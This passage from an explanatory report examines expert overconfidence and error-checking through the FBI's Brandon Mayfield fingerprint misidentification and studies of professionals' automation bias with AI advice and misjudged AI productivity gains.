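On a bell curve centred on 0.07 with this smaller spread, the chance that the effect is above 0.1 is about 27%, so her confidence should fall from 85% to 27%. The table gives the averages for the real psychologists, split by whether, by this calculation, they should have become less or more confident.

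| Required change | Confidence before | Confidence after | Bayesian calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| More confident | 68% | 80% | 97% |

Participants changed their beliefs a good deal, especially after unwelcome results. When a replication went against a finding, they revised their beliefs by about 60% of the amount the evidence warranted, compared with about 40% when it supported the finding. People defending their earlier beliefs would have revised them more after supportive replications than after unwelcome ones.

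The calculation is demanding because it assumes that the psychologist trusts the replication completely. She might reasonably think that a replication with different participants in a different setting is less precise than its standard error implies. If she doubled the standard error to 0.1, she would need to drop only to 57%, not 27%. McDiarmid checked for this by looking only at cases where people gave the replication the highest quality rating and saw only minor differences from the original study. These people still moved too little, ending at 17% where the calculation gave 4%, and at 83% where it gave 98%. Some of the shortfall is therefore probably real, but its size depends on how much trust a replication deserves.

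The psychologists showed little sign of protecting findings they liked. Some had predicted how they would respond to various possible results, and on average they changed their minds more than they had predicted. Those who had believed strongly in a finding were not clearly more critical of the replication's methods once they knew it had failed. But among people who started out equally confident, those who wanted a finding to hold up stayed slightly more confident in it, by about two percentage points for each step on a five-point scale.

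Psychologists who considered themselves experts on confirmation bias and motivated reasoning did no better than the rest. This may be because people see bias in others more readily than in themselves, or because bias played little part here and there was little for them to correct. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility moved their estimates slightly further in the right direction. However, they filled it in afterwards, and changing their minds may have led them to rate themselves as more humble.

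Even this study only partly tests how people respond to their own mistakes. Most of the findings were other people's work, and McDiarmid deliberately did not remind the psychologists of their earlier estimates. After a year, someone who had been 85% sure of an effect could put her confidence at 30% without realising how much she had changed her mind, or that she had been wrong. Lowering her estimate that much would be much harder with her earlier answer in front of her, and harder still if the failed finding were her own.

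## The FBI fingerprint error of 2004

On 13 April 2004, Spanish police reported that a fingerprint from a terrorist attack did not match Brandon Mayfield, the Oregon lawyer the FBI had identified. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI's laboratory told colleagues it was "absolutely confident" in its match. The match was wrong, and Mayfield later spent two weeks in jail.

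The Spanish police later identified the man who had left the print, so investigators could check which features the FBI's examiners had read correctly. They concluded that his print and Mayfield's were unusually similar, that the examiners had let Mayfield's print influence how they read the crime-scene print, and that the laboratory trusted its own staff too much. Experiments with other fingerprint examiners support parts of this account, although examiners in tests rarely mistake one person's print for another's.

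### From the bombing to the apology

The fullest account is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), which draws on interviews with about 70 people. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. The same day, police found a blue plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations. They sent fingerprint images, including two from the bag, to the FBI through Interpol.

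According to the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, Terry Green, a supervisor at the laboratory, marked features on one of the prints from the bag and, on 15 March, searched FBI databases covering more than 47 million people. The computer returned lists of up to 20 candidates. The next day, Green decided that the fourth candidate on one list had left the print. He then looked up the candidate's record and learned that the man was Mayfield, whom police had arrested as a teenager in 1985 on a charge that was later dropped.

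John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, confirmed the match on 19 March. Michael Wieners, who ran one of the laboratory's fingerprint units, agreed. The FBI began watching Mayfield around the clock that day. Agents learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but they found nothing to link him to the bombings.

After the Spanish report of 13 April, Wieners flew to Madrid and presented the FBI's case on 21 April. He left expecting the Spanish to accept it, but Spanish officials say they agreed only to re-examine the prints. Three Spanish teams did so, and in early May they told their director that they could not reconcile the differences between the prints. The two sides disagree about when the FBI heard this. According to an FBI email of 7 May, the Spanish were still divided.

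By then Mayfield was in jail. Journalists had started asking about an American suspect, and the FBI feared he would flee, so it arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, someone whose testimony a court needs. The FBI's affidavit described the Madrid meeting so ambiguously that the judge apparently thought the Spanish had accepted the match.

On 19 May, Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed fingerprint expert, also identified the print as Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May, and on 24 May the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised. It did not formally name Daoud as the source until 16 July.

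### How ten similar points became fifteen

Examiners compare fingerprints largely by the places where a ridge ends or splits in two, which they call points. Green charted 15 points that he thought the crime-scene print shared with Mayfield's. For the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, investigators checked all 15 against Daoud's finger:

| Green's 15 points, checked against Daoud's finger | Number |
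|---|---|
| Present, and of the type Green recorded | 3 |
| Present, but of a different type | 7 |
| Not present | 5 |

The first cause of the error was a coincidental similarity between the two men's fingerprints. Ten of the points lay in roughly the same places, with the same number of ridges between them. Investigators found no earlier report of more than eight or nine matching points in prints from different people.

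Searching a huge database makes such coincidences much more likely. Suppose that one finger in 100 million is similar enough to a given print to mislead an examiner. If detectives arrest a suspect on other evidence, the chance that any of his ten fingers is that similar is one in 10 million. A search of 47 million people, who have about 470 million fingers, should turn up four or five that are. Ken Smith, a member of the FBI's review panel, had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one had come from computer searches.

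Before the search, Green had marked seven points on the crime-scene print. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of them, each time to match Mayfield's more closely. Daoud's print shows that Green's original markings were correct for four of those five. Green also identified five points that did not exist. All were in blurred or ambiguous areas, and there is no evidence that he had noticed any of them before he saw Mayfield's print.

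Points found in this way add much less evidence than they seem to. If each extra matching point multiplied the odds that two prints come from the same finger by five, five extra points would multiply the odds by more than 3,000. But if Green would have found five extra points for any candidate who already looked promising, those points should not have changed the odds at all.

Green told investigators that when he compared prints, he did not consider how he had first marked them, so he never had to ask why his first reading had been wrong. The laboratory's rules did not forbid this or require him to record what he saw at each stage.

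The examiners also relied on much smaller details, such as pores and tiny dots between ridges. Wieners found one pair of dots very persuasive, though it appeared in only one of Mayfield's inked prints and not in another that the army had taken the same day, or in his prints from 1985. None of these details matched Daoud's finger. The examiners had counted the ones that resembled Mayfield's and attributed the rest to distortion.

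### Explaining away the differences

The examiners noticed that the whole upper left part of the crime-scene print didn't match Mayfield's, and Wieners said that this had given him "heartburn from the get-go". Under the laboratory's rules, a single difference that an examiner couldn't explain ruled out a match. Green attributed the mismatch to a second touch, perhaps by another person.

Two touches were possible, but the ridges ran smoothly from one part of the print to the other, and both parts showed the same pressure. After the Spanish report, Wieners searched all ten of Mayfield's fingerprints for the missing details and found none. He and Green concluded that either another person had made the second touch or Mayfield had made it with a part of his finger that the inked prints didn't cover. A matching detail would have supported their theory, but they did not treat its absence as evidence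 against it.

There were at least a dozen other differences. For example, two of the points were 1.52 mm apart in the crime-scene print but 1.09 mm apart in Mayfield's. Green attributed such differences to the finger slipping or twisting, although some distances were too long and others in the same direction were too short. The Inspector General found each explanation plausible on its own, but not all of them together. The FBI claimed 100% certainty, but if an examiner needs six independent explanations and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all six are right is only 53%.

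The agents investigating Mayfield reasoned similarly. When they found no record of a trip to Spain, they considered whether he had travelled under a false name or had touched the bag in the United States before someone else took it abroad.

### Checkers who knew the answer

Massey knew that Green had already declared a match when he checked it. It is unclear how much this affected him, because he declined to be interviewed and was not required to record his reasoning. Colleagues described him as independent, and he waited to see Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. But Wieners said that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his own review.

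Examiners and checkers at the laboratory almost never disagreed. Wieners had led his unit since 2001, and in thousands of identifications he had never had to settle a dispute between them. This could mean that the first examiners were careful or that the checks were poor at catching errors.

The Inspector General did not find enough evidence to blame the checking procedure, partly because Moses made the same mistake without any colleagues to please. However, Moses evidently knew what the FBI had concluded, since he later described how the number of matching points had moved him towards agreeing with it. His mistake shows that the prints could mislead an outsider, but not that he would have made it without knowing the FBI's answer.

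Two other examiners at the laboratory looked at the prints informally in March, and both noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult to finish in the time he had. The other did not believe the second-touch explanation, but he returned the prints and at most mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. Neither was an official checker, so nobody recorded their doubts. A supervisor who had asked everyone for a written opinion would have known in March that the examiners disagreed.

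### Faith in the examiners

The Spanish report gave the FBI its best chance to catch the error before the arrest. The Inspector General concluded that the laboratory failed to take the report seriously enough because it was overconfident in the skill and superiority of its examiners. The laboratory asked the people who had made the match to look again, instead of giving the prints to someone new. Wieners went to Madrid to explain the FBI's position and did not expect the Spanish to present theirs. According to a prosecutor's notes, he afterwards attributed the disagreement to the Spanish examiners' lower level of expertise.

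This looks like the closed-mindedness that some psychologists attribute to feeling expert, but the examiners also had ordinary reasons for confidence. Three experienced examiners had agreed, and they believed they had found 15 matching points, more than the 12 that many experts considered safe. By mid-April they also knew about Mayfield's religion and his terrorist client. Neither fact had played a part in the original match, but one examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American advertising.

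Even after accepting the error, the FBI explained it badly. Its *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case* blamed a poor-quality image. The review panel and the Inspector General's consultants all rejected this, and the consultants said that an examiner could have identified Daoud from the same image. Green, Massey and Wieners each wrote on 27 May that they should have judged the print unusable, but the laboratory later used it to identify Daoud. The Inspector General's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification* recommended that other examiners work out the causes of an error, because those who made it are likely to lack objectivity.

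### How much the pressure mattered

The FBI's own review gave more weight to the pressure of the case. Seven outside fingerprint experts met at the laboratory for two days in June 2004, and Stacey (2005) summarised their findings in *Report on the Erroneous Fingerprint Individualization in the Madrid Train Bombing Case*. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Analysts Faulted in Arrest of Portland Lawyer* reported that the review blamed the "inherent pressure" of such a prominent case and said that nobody expected the checkers to disagree with a respected supervisor.

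The Inspector General found no good evidence that pressure had caused the error. The laboratory often handled prominent cases without such mistakes. Green had also searched for at least seven other prints from the same investigation, under the same pressure, and had not declared a match for any of them.

The Inspector General's office had much more evidence than the panel, whose members could not take the images away to study. But the office's argument shows only that pressure was not enough to cause a false match. Pressure might still influence the decision when a candidate looks nearly right, even if it makes no difference when every candidate looks wrong. Only one of the prints had produced a candidate as close as Mayfield. The laboratory experiments on stress cannot show whether pressure contributed either, because nobody measured how stressed the examiners were.

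The Inspector General did find one way that a terrible crime could push an examiner towards a match. When examiners at the laboratory could neither confirm nor rule out a suspect, they usually declared the print of no value, and investigators never heard the suspect's name. An examiner who was 80% sure about a possible terrorist therefore had to either claim certainty or leave investigators unaware of him. The Inspector General recommended reporting such comparisons as "inconclusive", so that investigators could look for other evidence.

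### Showing examiners their own old cases

In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested how often an earlier verdict changes what an examiner sees, which a single case can't show. For each of five experienced examiners, they chose a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague showed the examiner that pair, said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case, and asked the examiner to ignore this and judge only the prints.

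Three of the five now said the prints did not match, a fourth could not decide, and the fifth gave the same answer as before.

Examiners sometimes change their minds without being told a misleading story. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Bradford Ulery and colleagues retested 72 examiners after about seven months, and the examiners repeated 89% of their matches. If each of Dror's five examiners had an 11% chance of changing their answer without the story, the chance that at least four would do so is below one in 1,000. The story about the FBI therefore very probably had an effect, despite the tiny sample. But the story was extreme, and it led examiners to reject true matches, whereas the FBI's examiners accepted a false one.

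In *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton used more ordinary stories, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. Six examiners each judged eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. They changed four of 24 earlier decisions when they heard a misleading story and two of 24 when they did not. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that examiners are sometimes inconsistent than that such stories sway them.

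### Seeing bias in other people

The bias blind spot is psychologists' term for the tendency to see bias in others but not in oneself. In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (2017), Jeff Kukucka and colleagues looked for it by surveying 403 experienced forensic examiners from 21 countries.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Bias is a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole | 71% |
| Bias is a cause for concern in my own field | 52% |
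| Bias influences my own judgements | 26% |

These answers do not strictly contradict one another. If a quarter of examiners were biased, everyone could reasonably be concerned about the profession, and the other three quarters would be right to say they were unaffected. But the examiners probably could not tell which group they belonged to. Many also thought they could overcome bias by trying to ignore their expectations, which Dror's five examiners had failed to do. Fewer than half supported blind testing.

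People usually look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts, where they are unlikely to find it. Green probably saw a ridge that seemed to end where Mayfield's did, and did not feel that he was distorting the evidence. Someone comparing his markings from before and after the search could have seen the changes at once.

Intelligence doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described common thinking errors to students and asked how likely they and other people were to make them. Students generally thought others were more prone to the errors, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. Those with higher cognitive ability had blind spots as large as everyone else's, and if anything slightly larger. Students without a blind spot were no better at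 avoiding the errors.

Ability did not protect students from many of the errors in the study, though able students may reasonably expect it to because they do better than others at most mental tasks. An experienced examiner could make a similar mistake by assuming that, because she is better than a novice at reading prints, she is also better at ignoring what a colleague has told her.

### How often examiners make false matches

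Fingerprint examiners look more reliable in tests of accuracy. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (2011), Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners made only six false matches in about 4,000 comparisons of usable prints from different fingers (roughly 0.1%). They made the opposite error much more often, wrongly ruling out 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same finger.

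Databases have grown since then, which could have made false matches more common. Austin Hicklin and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches of an Automated Fingerprint Identification System* (2025). They gave 156 examiners candidate prints from searches of the FBI's newer and larger system. The examiners made false matches in 0.2% of comparisons of prints from different fingers, so the larger database doesn't appear to have made false matches much more common.

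A low false-match rate for each comparison can still add up over a whole search. If an examiner compares a print with 20 wrong candidates and has a 0.1% chance of wrongly matching each one, the chance of at least one false match is about 2%. The true figure is probably lower, because most candidates on a list are easy to rule out.

False match rates are also much higher when prints from different people look very similar. In *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches* (2021), Jonathan Koehler and Shiquan Liu gave Chinese examiners two such pairs, and the false match rates were 16% and 28%. Results from two unusually hard pairs don't show how examiners perform in general, but Mayfield's case involved the same rare kind of close resemblance.

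In all these tests, the examiners worked alone and did not know what anyone else had concluded. The results are therefore good evidence of how well examiners read prints, but not of how well they check a colleague's match.

### Blind checking

In a blind check, the second examiner does not know what the first one decided. The 2011 accuracy study suggests this could work very well. No two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second examiner would have caught all six.

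An independent second check would work less well for very similar prints, because the same features can mislead both examiners. If each examiner has a 28% chance of wrongly matching a pair, two who work independently will both do so about 8% of the time. That is still far better than when the second examiner nearly always agrees with the first.

Hiding the first verdict is not enough if checkers can guess it. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 pairs sent for checking are true matches. A checker who approves every pair will be right 99.9% of the time, and nobody will notice if they never look at the prints. The teams that reviewed the FBI's procedures therefore proposed adding decoy prints, so that up to 10% of the blind checks would contain no true match.

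The Inspector General supported the idea but objected that only one check in each case would be blind and that it would always come first, so checkers would know when they could relax. Mixing a small share of non-matches into all the checks would avoid this. One consultant warned that convincing non-matches would be hard to find, since prints as similar as Mayfield's and Daoud's are rare.

The Inspector General's other recommendations dealt with the remaining causes. Examiners should record what they see in the crime-scene print before studying a suspect's print closely, so that later changes are visible. When another laboratory disagrees, the FBI should find out why and give the prints to new examiners. When a checker refuses to confirm a match, new examiners should start again, because a checker who meets with colleagues to resolve the dispute might simply be talked into agreeing.

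The FBI adopted much of this. By 2011 it was using blind checks for the kinds of identification with the greatest risk of error. In 2016, a council of scientists advising the US president reported that FBI examiners now had to document their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's, and separately record anything they added afterwards.

The Inspector General warned that the new record-keeping would require more staff or fewer cases, and checking every print blind would add to the work. A laboratory that lacks the staff or time could reserve the strictest checks for cases like Mayfield's, in which a database search produced the suspect and only one print was matched to him.

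## Professionals working with AI advice

Doctors make more mistakes when an AI system gives them wrong advice, even if they are trained to question it. Experience seems to reduce this problem but not remove it. Professionals also reject good advice. In one study, radiologists overruled about one in five correct suggestions, regardless of experience.

Professionals can also be wrong about whether AI is helping them. In a 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is a poor guide to how much time they save now. It is still good evidence that people can use a tool for months and misjudge its effect on their work.

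### Six cases, three with planted errors

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for it in 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

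| | No planted errors | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors, so a wrong recommendation probably did about twice as much harm as the averages suggest. If the errors didn't affect the other three cases, doctors' first choice was correct in only about 62% of the affected cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors. If the errors affected only those doctors, reading a wrong recommendation lowered the chance of a correct diagnosis by about 41 percentage points.

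No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial also can't rule out that it helped a little. Faulty advice in half of the cases is far more than most doctors would see at work, but it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the danger, because someone who sees three bad recommendations in an hour has more reason to become suspicious than someone who sees one a month.

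Warnings seem to help. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors trained in AI used the newer ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other AI models' ratings of how reliable the recommendation was. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a margin of error of about six points.

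The traffic lights may work less well on mistakes an AI system makes on its own. The researchers had planted the errors, so the three other models were not especially likely to share them. When a language model gets a case wrong without such interference, other models may well make the same mistake and give it a green light.

### How much experience protects

The best-known evidence on experience comes from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) looked. They saw a suggested rating with each mammogram, supposedly from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated these ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

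| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted the AI's wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well. A hospital that compared its radiologists only on cases where the AI was right could therefore wrongly conclude that experience no longer mattered.

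The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones but had no baseline, so some of the accuracy of about 80% may have come from the suggestions. In a study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than at baseline, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Correct advice made them ten times as likely to be right. This presumably means ten times the odds, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to 91%.

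The same review reports that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to check. AI explanations do not reliably help, and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more.

Inexperienced doctors also have the most to gain from AI advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI that looks for collapsed lungs, cites Taiwanese research in which correct AI output helped the most junior readers most. But emergency specialists in the pneumothorax study also improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases with the AI's help, so experienced doctors who ignore it may miss such cases too.

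### Overruling advice that was right

To find out whether expertise helps people judge advice, researchers have to count both how often people follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice. A doctor who ignored every suggestion would avoid automation bias completely, but she would lose the benefit of the good ones.

In the mammogram study, when the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists still gave a wrong rating roughly 20% of the time, and very experienced ones roughly 18%. Experience therefore had little effect on how often radiologists rejected good suggestions, though it made a big difference to how often they followed bad ones.

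Clinicians rejected correct AI advice more often in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a study of autism diagnosis in children. They were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis, so they went against its advice in more than a third of those cases. When the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis, they were right 40% of the time.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with and without advice from an invented AI system. The researchers directly measured two errors, being misled by the AI and keeping a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. They calculated a ratio for each error, and a value above 1 means that the error was a problem in that group.

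| Clinical experience | Misled by wrong advice | Kept a wrong answer against correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Up to 5 years | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 6–10 years | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 0.68 |

Both errors became less common with experience. Experienced doctors seem to have been more selective about the AI's advice, because simply trusting it less would have meant being misled less often but rejecting more good advice. This may have had little to do with judging the AI, though, since a doctor who recognises an infection immediately can see that the advice is wrong without knowing anything about the AI.

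Professionals can miss large improvements when they don't use advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either their usual resources alone or those resources plus a language model. The doctors with the model did not reason significantly better or work significantly faster than the others. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with only their usual resources, although the margin of error was 14 points.

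The doctors may have dismissed good answers, or they may not have known how to get them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, notes that a later trial of GPT-4 did find a modest improvement, and that the benefits may be larger when doctors receive AI training or when the AI is part of a collaborative process. Qazi and colleagues' results do not contradict the idea that training might help doctors use good advice, since their trained doctors did very well when the advice was sound.

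### Developers who thought they were faster

A wrong diagnosis can eventually come to light, but it is much harder for someone to discover that she would have finished sooner without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help to improve (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

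The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models from early 2025. The last column of the table applies each percentage to a task that would take two hours without AI.

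| | Effect of AI on working time | Time for a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 91 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 96 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 143 minutes |

With so few developers, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even 2% is far from what the developers believed. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

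The developers recorded their own task times, which the researchers could compare with screen recordings. Each developer therefore had some of the evidence that AI was slowing the group down, but nobody could detect the slowdown from a single task. A developer who spends two hours and 20 minutes fixing a bug with AI doesn't know that she could have fixed it in two hours without AI.

The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged how AI affected the time a task took. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have taken this as a sign that it also took less time. People make a similar mistake when they judge their own answers by how easily the answers came.

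The exact slowdown depends on the calculation. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Lijo reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 24% when comparing total hours, or 34% without adjusting for the slightly harder tasks that chance had assigned to AI. Lijo also calculated that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is wide because the developers did each task only once, with AI or without it. A developer may correctly remember several tasks on which AI saved her hours and still misjudge its average effect.

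### Why the 2025 slowdown is out of date

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, tentatively suggest a speedup. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, but both margins of error extend to a 9% slowdown.

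METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that would benefit most from AI were often missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one never finished any task on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. Some participants ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

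These problems probably make the measured speedup too small. METR thinks AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than in early 2025, but can't say how much more.

Some tasks were already missing from the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and large, open-ended tasks because they were hard to define. The participant also warned that it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later. However, the missing tasks don't explain the developers' misjudgement if the developers were thinking about the tasks they had done in the trial when they estimated AI's effect.

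The second experiment's published results do not compare belief with measurement in a similar way, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. A survey gives some reason to doubt that it has. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value when people use AI to do many small jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

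The respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so both results could be correct. But when METR examined seven people who reported gains of ten times or more, it could see the finished work of only two, and it was confident that both had exaggerated.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew about the first trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their estimates more realistic. They may equally have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work.

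### Whether knowing about AI improves self-assessment

The METR developers misjudged a tool that slowed them down, but AI clearly helped the people studied in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from a law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each.

The participants solved 13.0 problems on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier study of people without AI. They thought they had solved 16.5, and guessed that they would have solved 11.6 alone. They therefore credited AI with about five extra right answers, while the comparison with the earlier study suggests it added three or four.

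Much of the error probably came from overrating ChatGPT. Participants thought it would have solved 17.7 problems by itself, but it averaged 13.7. People who copy the AI's answers and believe nearly all of them are correct will naturally overestimate their own scores too.

A second study with 452 people suggests that AI did not make self-assessment worse. The researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates and included a group without AI. People with AI overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems, and people without it by 3.9. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a more recent experiment with 704 people, found no significant difference between people who had used an AI assistant and those who hadn't, either in how well they predicted their scores or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

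The finding that drew the most attention came from the first study, where people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more. The correlation was 0.21, so someone whose self-rating was one standard deviation above average overestimated their score by roughly 0.8 of a problem more than the average person. Neuroscience News overstated this small tendency in *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, which reported that AI-literate users were the most overconfident.

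People who rated themselves good at critically appraising or applying AI did not overestimate their scores significantly more than others. The questionnaire also measured how much people thought they knew about AI, which is closer to felt expertise than to knowledge. Feeling expert may lead people to overestimate themselves even if knowledge does not, as in the experiments on made-up financial terms. The researchers did not give the questionnaire to the people who worked without AI, so they cannot rule out that people who feel confident about technology overrate themselves at everything.

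Participants' sensitivity, meaning how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was low and unrelated to their knowledge of AI. They were more confident about a randomly chosen right answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their confidence averaged 82% when they were right and 77% when they were wrong. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most people rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per problem. They had done little reasoning of their own that could have warned them of a mistake.

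Doctors can also become more confident without learning anything new about the patient. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes changed their confidence but not their rating of the mammogram after seeing an AI's output. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. In the autism study, clinicians tended to be more confident when the AI was switched on, but their confidence was not related to whether the AI was right.

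AI advice can also make the general public less willing to admit ignorance. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which 44% of people without AI were willing to say they didn't know, but only 3% of those with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the share among those with AI to 8%.

### Time saved by not checking

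One way to work faster with AI is to stop checking its output, and a person who does this will feel that the tool is helping. Lijo's paper includes a mathematical model of the trade-off. It treats checking as a search for an error that may or may not be there:

Chance of missing an error = e^(−minutes spent checking ÷ κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error. The best checking time depends on how often the AI is wrong:

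Best checking time = κ × ln(error rate ÷ threshold)

Threshold = κ ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing one)

Both costs are in minutes. If the error rate is below the threshold, checking takes more time than it saves.

Suppose an analyst needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, and that an error she misses takes someone ten hours to deal with later. She should then stop checking a draft when the chance that it still contains an error falls to 0.85%. If 10% of the AI's drafts contain an error, she should check each one for about 12 minutes, and 0.85% of her finished drafts will still contain one. But if she wrongly thinks that only 1% of the AI's drafts contain an error, she will check each one for less than a minute, and 8.5% of her finished drafts will contain one. She will save 12 minutes of her own time per draft, but after counting the time later spent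 on the errors she missed, the net loss is about half an hour per draft.

In this model, too much suspicion loses less time than too little. If she believed every draft contained an error, she would check for 24 minutes and lose only about seven minutes overall. But the model leaves out the harm from rejecting good drafts, which the studies of doctors suggest can be considerable.

The trials described here varied the advice or warnings people received, not how tired or stressed they were. But Lijo's model gives an idea of what fatigue could do.

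If the analyst were tired and took twice as long to find an error without realising it, but still checked for 12 minutes, she would miss 29% of the errors. 2.9% of her finished drafts would then contain an error, more than three times as many as when she is rested. She would have followed her usual routine, so nothing about her own behaviour would alert her. Links to sources or automatic tests would help her find errors faster, whether or not she knew she was tired.

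## People approving the actions of AI agents

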